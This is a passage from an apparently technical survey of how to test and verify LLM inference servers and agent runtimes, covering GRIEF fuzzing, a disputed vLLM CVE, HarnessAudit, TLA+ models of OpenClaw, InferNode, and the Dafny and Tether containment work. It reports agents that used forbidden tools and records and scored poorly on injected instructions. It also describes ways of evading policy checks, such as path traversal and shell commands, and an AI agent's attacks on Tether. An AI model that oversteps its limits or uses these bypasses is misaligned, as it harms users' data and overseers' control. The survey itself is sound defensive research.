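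*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that varies the timing of requests as well as their content. Its input is a trace, a timed list of events such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting. GRIEF alters traces by shifting events in time, adding or removing events, or splicing traces together. One kind of splice fills the cache and then sends a burst of requests that compete for it. GRIEF monitors response times, memory use and cache activity, and keeps the traces that put the server under unusual strain.

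GRIEF first looks for visible anomalies such as timeouts, stalls and corrupted output. It then replays the suspicious trace with randomness off and compares the answers token by token. A difference alone proves little, because rounding can tip the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. At the first position where the answers differ, GRIEF therefore calculates

Δ = L(replayed token) − L(original token),

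where L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token during the replay. If the original token is among the top candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near-tie. Otherwise it reports a failure. It can also follow the server's cache blocks directly and look for a block that the wrong request has reused. It files a finding of this kind only if at least two-thirds of repeat runs reproduce it.

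Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, another open-source inference engine, using a small model with half a billion weights. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which developers confirmed. Their breakdown by type covers 13:

| Failure | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| State corruption, such as one request affecting another's output | 7 | 7 |
| Abnormal slowness, such as one request starving others | 4 | 2 |
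| Server crashes or stops making progress | 2 | 1 |

In one of the vLLM findings, a single client could starve all the others of service. Before the attack, eight simulated users completed 3,618 requests and waited a median of 12 milliseconds for the first token. The attacker then repeated one permitted type of request for 47 minutes, one at a time. During that time, only 16 of the users' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error. Zhao and colleagues traced the delay to the operating system, which kept suspending the loop that drives the GPU for all users.

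SGLang crashed when valid requests for a base model and two adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise the model) arrived close together while the cache was under pressure. GRIEF found this combination in about two minutes, and the resulting trace of 53 events crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds. Because the crash comes some time after the requests that cause it, the server's logs show normal work until just before the crash. A developer who had only the logs would struggle to find the cause.

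The campaign covered two engines, and Zhao and colleagues note that distributed servers and other hardware may need extra work. They add that GRIEF cannot show the absence of bugs and that its results depend on the starting traces, the mutations and the time available. They shared the fuzzer's code but withheld the traces for particular vulnerabilities until disclosure was complete. This was responsible, but at first outsiders could only rerun the method, not reproduce the individual findings.

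### A disputed failure

The most serious-looking finding also shows how hard it is to judge a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues gave vLLM arithmetic problems under three conditions: alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request meant to trigger a suspected cache error. In one problem, a woman receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model answered 87 in all ten trials when the problem ran alone, but 63 in all ten when it ran alongside the trigger, leaving out the first 24. Ordinary requests did not change the answers.

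This finding became CVE-2026-7141. VulDB's *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, the original report, attributes it to vLLM reusing memory blocks without clearing them, so that one request uses data left over from another. The report assumes that output should be fully deterministic at temperature 0, where the runtime always picks the top-scoring token.

By late October 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) had marked the vulnerability as disputed and noted that the proposed patch had not fixed it. The entry quotes a third party's harmless explanation. vLLM groups requests by arrival time, and groups of different shapes can use different GPU kernels, which add numbers in a different order. This changes the rounding, which can change the answer.

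The answers stayed stable when ordinary requests ran alongside, which is evidence against the rounding explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the trigger may produce a group of a different shape. Another experiment fits the rounding explanation rather well. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, the wrong answers stayed identical. Leftover data would presumably vary with the text that produced it, whereas rounding might depend only on the shape of the group. vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of grouping. If the model still answered 63 with that setting on, rounding would be an unlikely cause.

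Someone looking up the bug could get quite different impressions depending on the source. As of June 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-7141 Detail* showed a low severity score and recommended the patch. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7141* rates the impact as moderate and warns of possible information disclosure.

### Checking memory accesses instead of answers

*KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks how the engine uses its cache, which avoids the problem of judging answers. For every cache block, the tool records which requests may read or write it and which entries the engine has filled since it last assigned the block. It reports an error if a request touches a block without permission or reads an unfilled entry. Ordinary memory checkers miss these errors because the engine reserves the whole cache as one piece of GPU memory, so any address inside it looks valid.

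In one SGLang bug, for example, the engine released a block that its shared cache still used. Another request could then overwrite the block, and the engine would read the wrong data for later prompts with the original opening. KVGuard reports the faulty release, which may come many requests before anyone sees a bad answer. It detected all 29 past cache bugs that Cheong and colleagues collected from vLLM and SGLang. It also found three new problems in vLLM and five in SGLang, with no false alarms. A tool like this could help settle the dispute over CVE-2026-7141, since it detects reads of a reused block's old contents.

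KVGuard checks only what happens while it is running, so it can find a bug only if the workload triggers it. It also depends on code inserted at 180 places in vLLM and 177 in SGLang, and it would miss a cache access that bypassed all of them. The slowdown is modest for large models. Each token took 3.0% longer on vLLM and 7.4% longer on SGLang with a model of 14 billion weights, but the time per token more than tripled at high load with a model of one billion weights. Cheong and colleagues intend the tool for development, not for live services.

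The past bugs also suggest what GRIEF's eight-hour runs with one small model could have missed. Cheong and colleagues reproduced the 29 bugs using 12 model families. Many of the bugs involve a particular feature, such as moving cache blocks to CPU memory, and a fuzzer will not find bugs that depend on a feature it never turns on.

### Auditing what agents do

A tester can check an agent runtime by comparing the agent's actions with a list of what the agent may do. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) take this approach in HarnessAudit, where "harness" means an agent runtime. Their benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each task is an ordinary request, such as processing a refund, but the agents can also reach tools and records that they should not use. A typical task involves four or five agents with different roles. Most tasks run on simulated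 services, but the ten software tasks use real files.

For each role, the researchers specified which tools are required, unnecessary or forbidden, which records are in scope and what information the agent may pass on. The agents don't see these rules. HarnessAudit logs every tool call with its arguments and result, every message between agents, and the state of the services before and after. When the run ends, a program compares the log with the rules. Anyone with the log can repeat that comparison without running the agents again. GPT-5.4 judges questions that fixed rules can't settle, such as how well an agent coped with injected instructions.

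HarnessAudit gives graded scores from 0 to 1 instead of pass rates. Every use of a forbidden tool subtracts 0.30 and every use of an unnecessary one subtracts 0.15, so four forbidden calls of the same kind reduce that part of the score to zero. The score for staying within limits averages three parts: ordinary tools, access to records and files, and information flow. The overall score multiplies that average by a weighted mix of task completion (70%), valid actions (15%) and stability under disruption (15%).

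| Runtime and model | Task completion | Staying within limits | Handling injected instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| OpenClaw, ChatGPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| OpenClaw, GLM 5V Turbo | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K2.6 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
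| OpenClaw, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Codex, ChatGPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but its results table gives 0.41. Combinations that completed more of the work tended to go further outside their limits. Every combination did worst on access to records and files. In a separate comparison, teams of agents did worse than single agents, scoring 0.64 for tool use and 0.63 for access, against 0.91 and 0.85. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may score differently. Each task ran only once, so small differences in score may be due to chance.

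These scores are limited evidence about the runtimes, because the rules were in the auditor's files and HarnessAudit applied them only after the run had ended. A low score therefore shows that agents overstep when they have to judge the limits for themselves, not that OpenClaw's policy checks failed, since nobody had given OpenClaw those rules to enforce. To test the runtime, an auditor could load the same rules into its policy and search HarnessAudit's logs for forbidden calls that still took effect.

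### A policy engine with 9,500 tests

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announces seven open-source packages for controlling agents. One is a policy engine that intercepts each action before it runs and checks it against the operator's rules. The check takes under 0.1 milliseconds 99% of the time. Microsoft reports continuous fuzzing and more than 9,500 tests across the packages.

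A suite of this size is good evidence of how the software behaves in the situations its developers thought of, and it will catch many later changes that break that behavior. But a test's expected result can be wrong, as in OpenClaw's username test, and passing the suite doesn't show whether an operator's own rules are sensible.

Tests of the engine also don't show that every action reaches it. The toolkit attaches to other agent frameworks through their extension points, such as LangChain's callbacks. If a tool's code opens a network connection without triggering a callback, the engine can't intercept it. Testing each integration can reveal such gaps but can't rule them all out.

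Some of the toolkit's defences are also hard to test conclusively. For example, Microsoft lists an intent classifier as a defence against attacks that hijack an agent's goal. Tests can measure how often the classifier is right on a sample of text, but an attacker will look for text it misclassifies. Microsoft cautions that no security layer is a complete solution.

### What a run without failures implies

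Developers choose their tests deliberately, so 9,500 passing tests do not give a failure rate. Random testing can give one, under strict conditions. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures a day at a million requests a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 300. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million clean runs.

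Independent trials are hard to get from an inference server. If a bug depends on a state that the cache reaches once in a long session, 10,000 requests in one session may amount to very few independent trials. Restarting the server before each request would make the trials more independent, but it would also clear the long-lived state in which many cache bugs occur. For the bound to be meaningful, a tester should probably count each session as one trial.

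The bound also assumes that future inputs arrive in the same proportions as the test inputs, but attackers choose their inputs. Suppose a parser fails on only one value of a 64-bit length field. The chance that 10,000 random values include that one is about 1 in 2,000 trillion, so the test will almost certainly pass. An attacker who reads the source code can find the value and use it every time.

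A good fuzzer uses feedback from each run to choose the next input. This makes its search more effective, but also makes its inputs unlike ordinary traffic. We therefore can't use a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing to estimate the failure rate for customers' requests or to bound what an attacker could do.

### The case for fuzzing anyway

Fuzzing can find real bugs with little effort in the code people actually run. GRIEF needed only eight hours per engine, and it tested live servers through their documented interfaces. Nobody had to write a complete specification or build a simplified version of the server first. Fuzzing can also test the bundled libraries and GPU kernels, which proofs often assume are correct. A fuzzer that sent damaged images to vLLM might have reached the FFmpeg decoder flaw.

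A failure that anyone can reproduce is also strong evidence against a security claim. An outsider who has the trace can crash SGLang without trusting Zhao and colleagues or understanding the scheduler. For a project with no formal methods expertise, fuzzing is probably the best place to start, and commissioned audits and AI bug-finding services can then look for what it misses. Engineers can sometimes turn a fuzz test into a proof later, because the test already contains a precise rule for what counts as failure.

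## What does model checking an agent runtime establish?

A model checker can try every order in which the steps of two overlapping requests might run, while a test tries only one. OpenClaw's maintainers modeled the runtime's riskiest paths in TLA+, a specification language, and checked the models with the model checker TLC.

### States, steps and invariants

A TLA+ model has variables, and their values at one moment make up a state. The model also defines a starting state and the allowed steps, each written as a formula that relates the values before the step to the values after it. For example, a step that adds a request to a queue contains pending′ = pending + 1, where the prime marks the new value. A formula can describe one state, a pair of states or a whole sequence of states, called a behaviour (Kuppe, 2023). An invariant, such as pending ≤ 3, is a formula about single states that should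 hold in every state the system can reach.

TLC begins at the starting state and takes every allowed step, then every allowed step from each resulting state, until it finds no new states. It checks the invariant in every state it reaches. If the invariant fails, TLC prints a counterexample trace, which lists the steps from the start to the failure. Kuppe mentions a bug at Amazon whose shortest trace had 35 steps, which a reviewer would be very unlikely to construct by hand.

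The search can finish only if the number of states is finite. *Applications and Limitations of the SPIN model checker* (Radziwiłowicz, 2026) describes how SPIN, another checker, ensures this by giving every variable a fixed size and limiting a model to 255 processes at once. TLC users likewise choose bounds, such as two simultaneous requests. Small bounds are attractive because the number of possible orders of events grows quickly. If n requests each take two steps, those steps can occur in (2n)!/2ⁿ orders, which is 6 for two requests, 113,400 for five and over 2,000 trillion for ten. Many orders pass through the same states, so TLC visits far fewer states than there are orders, but a large model can still take days.

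### Two pairing requests at once

OpenClaw's owner can approve a pairing request to let a new person message the assistant. The project claims that the number of pending requests on a channel never exceeds a cap, even when requests overlap.

Suppose the cap is three and two requests are already pending. A careless program handles each new request in two steps. It reads the number pending, then adds the request if the number it read was below three. With two new requests, A and B, TLC would find this trace:

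| Step | Number pending | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | Waiting | Waiting |
| A reads the number | 2 | Has read "two" | Waiting |
| B reads the number | 2 | Has read "two" | Has read "two" |
| The program adds A | 3 | Added | Has read "two" |
| The program adds B | 4 | Added | Added |

Four of the six possible orders end with four requests pending. The other two are safe because one request finishes before the other starts. An ordinary test that sends the requests one after the other would cover only those two orders.

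The fix is to make the check and the write atomic, so nothing else can happen between them. Whichever request goes first then raises the number to three, and the program refuses the other. No allowed step leads to four, so the trace is no longer possible. The change also reduces the model from 13 reachable states to 5.

The modeler wrote the check as a single step, so it is atomic in the model. The program needs a lock to make it atomic, and TLC does not examine that lock. llama.cpp's Android binding also had a lock, but some of the code that needed it did not acquire it.

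### What OpenClaw's models cover

OpenClaw's documentation has eight groups of claims under five paths, and the pairing cap is one of those groups. "Passing" runs should find no violation, while "broken" runs use a model with a deliberate bug and should produce a counterexample.

| Path | Claim | Passing runs | Broken runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway exposure | When the gateway accepts connections from other machines, a token or password blocks attackers who lack it | 2 | 1 |
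| Command execution and approvals | Running a command on a paired machine requires an allowlist, a declared command and, where configured, live approval; nobody can replay an approval | 2 | 2 |
| Pairing | Requests expire, stay within the cap and create no duplicates, even when they overlap | 6 | 6 |
| Message gating and intake | In groups where people must mention the assistant, an unauthorised control command cannot get around that rule; OpenClaw processes a resent message only once | 5 | 5 |
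| Session separation | Direct messages from different people share a session only if the configuration links them | 3 | 3 |

The broken runs guard against a check that passes for the wrong reason. If the pairing model had left out the step in which requests arrive, the number pending would stay at two and the invariant would hold trivially. The broken version, with its separate read and write, would also pass, which would expose the mistake. But the broken run shows only that the model can detect the bug its author planted, and it might still miss a different one.

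The models omit several properties from the earlier sections. The command claim covers paired machines, not the host that runs the gateway. No modeled claim covers which files a tool may open, so the models provide no support for the workspace claim.

A model that records "the command is on the allowlist" only as true or false also can't represent the ways OpenClaw misread commands. The gateway claim has a similar limit. A token blocks an attacker who lacks it, but OpenClaw's client used to send the token to any address named in a tool call. OpenClaw, then called Moltbot, had published these claims by 27 January 2026, just before researchers began to file the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues counted. The claims and the advisories can both be right, because model checking tests only what the model's author included.

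### When the model and the code differ

The project's maintainers state that TLC's results hold only within the states it explores, that some claims assume correct deployment and configuration, and that the models do not verify the full TypeScript implementation. They also warn of drift, where the code and its model stop matching. For example, if a developer adds a second function that writes pairing requests without the lock, the unchanged model will still pass.

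Drift is hard to judge from outside, as the session claims show. On 8 July 2026, OpenClaw's *Formal verification* said that direct-message sessions stay separate by default. By 28 October it said that the default setting shares one session across a single owner's direct messages, and that sessions stay separate if the operator chooses an isolating setting. The difference matters to anyone whose assistant several people can message. The names of the runs did not change. Either the default changed or the earlier description was wrong, and an outsider can't tell which rule TLC checked without seeing the models.

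The models' repository contained a partial defence against mismatches between the model and the code. In January 2026, vignesh07's *clawdbot-formal-models* described a script that extracts tool names and groups from OpenClaw's source code for comparison with the model. A planned automatic job would have failed whenever the two differed. The comparison would catch a renamed tool, but not a change in the order of two steps.

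*Smart Casual Verification of CCF's Distributed Consensus and Consistency Protocols* (2024) describes a closer link between model and code in CCF, the Microsoft software behind the Azure Confidential Ledger service. Its developers combine model checking with automated testing to bind their TLA+ specification to the C++ code. One way to make such a link is to log the real program's steps during tests and check that the model allows each of them. This can detect mismatches only in behaviour that some test triggers, so the link to the program still depends on test coverage, even though the search of the model is exhaustive. A proof about the executable code itself would avoid this gap but usually takes much more work.

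### "Was model-checked" and "can be audited now"

On 30 May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation gave instructions for cloning the models' repository and running any check with one command. By 8 July, GitHub returned "Repository not found", although the documentation still gave the cloning instructions. In the latest available version, from 28 October, the maintainers have removed the instructions, describe the models in the past tense, and advise readers to ask in the project's channels for a current location. No automatic check in the main project runs the models.

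It is still reasonable to believe that OpenClaw's pairing logic was model-checked, because the documentation is specific and includes caveats, and the repository was public for months. But this supports only a claim about past checks, and the documentation doesn't give the model's bounds or tie the results to any release. To audit the claim now, an outsider needs the model files, the bounds and the version of OpenClaw they describe. Anyone who cloned the repository while it was public can still run the checks, because it included a fixed copy of TLC, but they can't know whether they have the last version.

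The claims have lasted longer than the evidence for them. The documentation of coderClaw, a fork of OpenClaw, repeats them with OpenClaw's name replaced by its own. Even a perfect check of OpenClaw would not cover code that the fork had changed.

Publishing models that others can rerun is not especially hard. An unrelated package's documentation, *Formal verification and trace evidence*, gives the commands for running its TLA+ models and lists what they leave out, such as how the database isolates transactions. The package's automatic checks run a small model on each change and require four deliberately broken versions to fail in the expected ways. The developers leave a search of 188 million states out of these checks because it takes too long.

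### InferNode's three tools

InferNode is an open-source operating system based on Bell Labs' Inferno, and it can run as a program on Linux, macOS or Windows. Each agent running on it sees only its namespace, a private view of the files, devices and services that its user has supplied. The agent has no path it could use to name anything outside that namespace.

The website makes strong claims for this design. According to InferNode's *Formally verified. Not just claimed*, three tools confirm isolation "across every possible sequence of operations", and the attack surface is zero. InferNode's *An agent that lives in your namespace* is more specific about what each tool checked:

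| Tool | What it examines | Property checked | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ | A description of namespaces | After the system copies a namespace for a child process, the child's changes never affect the parent | 2,035 states |
| SPIN | A description of the locks | Processes never block each other forever, and they take locks in the right order | 4,830 states |
| CBMC | The kernel's C code | No array overruns, integer overflows or errors in counting references to objects | 113 checks |

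Using different model checkers for different tasks is sensible. In Radziwiłowicz's synthetic benchmarks, SPIN did better than TLC on concurrent algorithms, and CBMC was the better choice for sequential C programs.

InferNode's models are also far easier to audit than OpenClaw's. NERVsystems, which first hosted the code, has archived its copy and links to a maintained repository, infernode-os/infernode. OpenSSF's *infernode*, an entry in which the developers certify their own practices, lists that repository as public and dates version 0.1 to 9 April 2026. The developers say that all the specifications, models and scripts are open source and that the checks run automatically on every change. Outsiders can test InferNode's claims, though these are less careful than OpenClaw's caveats.

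### What the broad wording leaves out

The "billions of states" on InferNode's website come from one search. InferNode's *Safe agents are free agents* reports an exhaustive check of 11 invariants over 19.3 million states, and 3.17 billion states in "an extended run" that it does not call exhaustive. If the larger run stopped before visiting every state, it found no violations in the states it visited but left others unchecked. The 2,035 states in the table may come from an older or smaller model. In any case, state counts are a poor measure of assurance. In the pairing example, the broken design has more states than the correct one, and allowing extra requests would increase both counts without checking any new property.

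A more serious gap is that the documented properties don't restrict which files the agent inherits from its parent's namespace. The TLA+ property in the table covers changes that a child makes after the copy. The website also says that a resource mounted after the copy can't appear in the child unless the child mounts it. But if the parent could already see the user's SSH keys, a correct copy would let the agent see them too.

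Separate code hides such files. It replaces each sensitive folder with a substitute that contains only permitted items. An eight-step policy does this for the main system folders and finally for the root. Another function then confirms that dangerous paths are gone and required ones remain. This check is useful each time it runs, but it covers only the paths its developers thought to include. The properties listed for the three tools do not include the restriction policy, so the promise that an agent can't find the user's keys depends mostly on code that the listed checks don't cover.

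CBMC examines the real C code, so those 113 checks don't rely on a separate model that could drift from it. As Zucker explains, CBMC unrolls each loop to a chosen depth and passes the result to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas. CBMC can miss an error on a later pass through the loop unless it also shows that the loop never runs that long.

The result also depends on what the developers assume about each function's inputs. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that functions often rely on assumptions that their callers satisfy but the functions don't enforce. For example, a function may be safe only because every caller checks an index before passing it on. CBMC can confirm that the function is safe for valid indexes, but a new caller that skips the check would still break it. Sun and colleagues use AI agents to propose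 such assumptions and a solver to verify them.

C also makes up only 23.6% of the repository, according to NERVsystems' *InferNode*. Another 56.8% is Limbo, Inferno's own programming language, which CBMC does not read. The virtual machine that runs Limbo programs and the parts that connect it to the host are written in C. Anyone relying on isolation must also trust the host operating system and the compiler that turns Limbo programs into machine code.

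InferNode also cites a test of the underlying architecture against 629 prompt injection attacks, with a 0% success rate for "cross-tool" attacks, presumably attempts to reach a tool the agent wasn't given. An injected instruction can still misuse a tool the user supplied, so the attack surface is small at best.

The gap in the restriction policy looks fairly easy to close, at least in a model. The variable would be the set of paths the agent can see, the steps would be the policy's eight operations, and the invariant would require every visible path to be on the allowlist after the last step. A deliberately broken version could skip the step that restricts the root folder. The developers would then need to tie the model to the code that performs those steps, or the model could stop matching the code, as OpenClaw's may have done.

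## Can the layer between a model and its tools be proved to enforce a policy?

The layer can be proved to enforce a policy if the runtime is small and offers the model only a few kinds of action. The main difficulty is that nobody can specify what a language model will output. Verification researchers therefore prove that the runtime stays within its policy whatever the model outputs. The proof then depends on the runtime's code and the policy, both of which people can write down.

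### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions

Program verifiers can already handle unknown input. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer can declare a method without writing its body. The verifier then has only the method's return type to work with, so a proof about the surrounding code must hold for every value of that type.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this technique to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. The paper declares the language model as a method with no body that returns an `Action`. The proof holds whether the action came from a well-behaved model, a model following a stranger's injected instructions, or a random number generator.

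PocketFlow arranges an agent's work as a graph. Each node does one job and returns a label, and the runtime's dispatch loop follows the edge with that label to the next node. The verified version accepts four types of action. Its policy restricts three kinds of event that can result:

- The runtime may read a file only if the path is under the workspace root.
- It may call a tool only if the tool is on an allowlist.
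- It may take another step only while the number of steps is below a limit.

The policy applies to events rather than requests. The model may output any request, but the runtime must turn a forbidden one into an event with no effect.

### Matching the runtime to a specification

Moon and Varshney describe the runtime at two levels. The abstract specification briefly states which events may follow which actions, and the operational model follows PocketFlow's dispatch loop in more detail. They then prove refinement, which means that the operational model allows no behavior that the specification rules out.

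At both levels, a step begins in a state s, takes an action a, produces an event e and ends in a state s′. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must meet. With M for the abstract specification and I for the operational model, refinement has three conditions:

- Matching start: the starting states of M and I correspond.
- Matching steps: if M and I are in corresponding states and I takes a step on some action, M can take a step on the same action that produces a corresponding event and ends in a corresponding state.
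- Preserved safety: for each such pair of steps, if M's step meets M's policy, I's step meets I's policy. In symbols, Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M′) ⇒ Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I′).

Dafny also has to prove that M meets its own policy for every possible sequence of actions. The theorem is that every step of I then meets I's policy, whichever actions the model chooses.

The proof is by induction on the length of any sequence of actions. M and I start in corresponding states, and whenever I takes a step, M can take a matching step on the same action, so they stay in correspondence. M therefore has a run on the same actions as I. Every step of that run meets M's policy because M is safe for all sequences, so by preserved safety, every step of I's run is safe too.

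Someone judging the guarantee therefore needs to read the policy and the definition of "corresponding" and decide whether these express what they want, but doesn't need to follow the dispatch loop line by line.

### Following a file read

Suppose the workspace root is `/home/ana/work`.

| Path the model asks to read | Does it begin with the root? | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/work/notes.txt` | Yes | Produces a read event and adds the path to its record of reads |
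| `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` | No | Produces an event with no effect and leaves the record alone |
| `/home/ana/work/../.ssh/id_rsa` | Yes | Produces a read event, although the path leads to Ana's private key |

For `notes.txt`, the abstract specification has a matching step that also permits the read. For the key in the second row, the matching step does nothing. Both steps meet the policy, and the two descriptions still correspond.

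The third row follows from the wording of the policy. Judging by its name, the proved clause, `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`, compares text. A path can start with the workspace root and still lead outside it, because two dots in a path mean "go up one folder". Unless other code resolves the path before the check, the agent can still read the key even though the theorem holds. A link inside the workspace that points elsewhere would have the same effect, as it did in several of OpenClaw's flaws.

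The theorem is therefore weaker than the workspace claim in the opening section, which concerns the file that actually opens. A stronger version could put the resolved path in the event. The code that resolves paths would then need its own proof or a place in the trusted base, and the runtime would have to prevent anyone from changing a link after the check and before the read.

### What the proof takes for granted

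The theorem applies to real files and tools only if every outside effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface and appears there as an event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. It is complete mediation, which vLLM and OpenClaw both lacked. PocketFlow's nodes are Python classes, so a developer could presumably write one that opens a network connection directly, and Dafny would have no event to check.

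The Dafny compiler turns the verified program into Python, which leaves less room for the running code to drift from what was proved than a separate TLA+ model does. The guarantee doesn't cover the original PocketFlow, which is different code. It also relies on the correctness of the Dafny verifier and compiler, the parser that turns the model's text into an `Action`, and a small piece of Python that passes the `Action` to the loop. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

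The operational model leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults, so a proof of this kind would not have found the race between two pairing requests that a model checker can find. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified loop inside a sandbox to limit the damage from anything that bypasses the loop.

### Four runs and an empty clause

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow, and Dafny checked them. In the automated seven-phase pipeline, the model that writes the safety property sees the interface but not the implementation. If it saw the implementation, it might describe what the code already does, and the code would satisfy that description even if it was unsafe.

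Each specification must meet three conditions before the final check. It must parse and type-check within 30 seconds. A version with the main content of the proof removed must fail, and so must a version with a plausible modelling error added.

Moon and Varshney tried two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. They made four runs in all, comparing results with and without the barrier. Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path through a workflow. Writing the specifications and proofs took the most computation, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Every path passed all three gates and the final check.

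One of those successes was hollow. The document agent keeps a list of the documents it has read, `docs_read`, and may read only those in `allowed_docs`. The pipeline's fixed template had no fields for documents, only for file reads and tool calls. Without the barrier, the language model could see that `docs_read` had no counterpart in the template, so it left the template's list of tool calls unchanged at every step. The safety clause was

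for every j < |tool_calls|, tool_calls[j] ∈ allowed_tools.

Because `tool_calls` stayed empty, there was no j to check, so the clause was vacuously true. It would have been true even if the agent had read every forbidden document in the collection.

The gates missed this because they check that the proof as a whole depends on its assumptions, not that each safety clause ever applies to anything. With the barrier on, the language model couldn't see `docs_read` and recorded document reads as tool calls, so the clause then applied to something, though under a misleading name.

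Moon and Varshney propose an extra gate that would require each safety clause to apply to at least one reachable state. For the document agent, this would mean finding a run in which `tool_calls` isn't empty. OpenClaw's deliberately broken TLA+ models serve a similar purpose. The gate would take little work and would have caught this failure, but it wouldn't detect a clause that applies to the wrong thing.

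### What a shell command does to the guarantee

If a developer added a general action, `Shell(command)`, the simplest policy would be to permit every shell event. Dafny would easily prove the new clause, because it forbids nothing. The model could then run `cat /home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` without producing a read event. The clause about reads would still be true of every recorded read, but it would no longer limit which files the agent could read.

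A stricter policy could permit only commands on an allowlist. The proof would then establish only that each command's text matches the list, and OpenClaw's failed allowlist showed that such a match guarantees little. Describing the effects of every possible command isn't practical, because a shell can start any program on the machine.

Moon and Varshney conclude that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the developer chooses. They are right, but this is a problem for runtimes like OpenClaw, whose users want an interface as broad as the shell. The proof also covers only four types of action. Each new type adds cases to the proof, and they leave open whether the method will scale to interfaces with dozens of types.

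### Tether: watching what a command does

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent use the shell and checks each command's effects rather than its text. It runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, which keeps the command's changes separate from the real files. A tracer records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system), and a proxy holds its network requests. Tether translates these records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`, and checks them against a policy. If they comply, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

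The policy depends on each file's confidentiality label, which ranges from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report to GitHub but not a company's inventory, `servers.csv`.

| Command | Inferred action | Label on the report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | `uploadNet` from the report to GitHub | Public | Allow |
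| Copy `servers.csv` over the report | `copy` from the inventory to the report | Changes from Public to Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | `uploadNet` from the report to GitHub | Sensitive | Deny |

The two upload commands are identical, so a checker that looked only at the command would have to treat them the same. Tether distinguishes them because a copy gives the destination file the source's label, or the destination folder's label if that is stricter. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate files.

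Tether also keeps a label T for everything the model has seen. When a command prints a file r, Tether updates

T ← T ⊔ σ(r),

where σ(r) is the file's label and ⊔ picks the stricter of the two. This is the arbitrary-action assumption again, applied to memory: once the model has seen a secret, anything it writes might contain that secret. If the agent prints the inventory on screen, it can no longer upload even a harmless report to GitHub, because none of Tether's actions lowers T.

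Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, so the definition they reason about is the one that runs. They proved that seven invariants of a 24-rule policy hold for every finite sequence of abstract actions. For example, data labelled Secret never enters the model's context, and Sensitive data reaches only local machines or the application's own services. A language model helped write the proofs, which is acceptable because Lean checks them.

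The translation from system calls to abstract actions has not been proved correct. If the tracer misses a copy into the report, the report keeps its Public label, and the policy engine applies its rules correctly but approves an action it should block. The translation is deliberately cautious, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed between them. The trusted base also includes the operating system kernel, the temporary file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

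To test the translation, Sistla and colleagues generated chains of file operations whose correct abstract actions they knew in advance. They ran each chain with randomly chosen commands and system calls and compared Tether's decisions with the expected ones. They also had an AI agent attack Tether in a test environment. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as they fixed gaps, such as a failure to track hard links (second names for the same file).

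### Agenra: permissions that run out

Some policies limit how often something may happen, so the runtime has to remember what the agent has already used. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such limits, with a core in Lean that checks each tool call before it runs.

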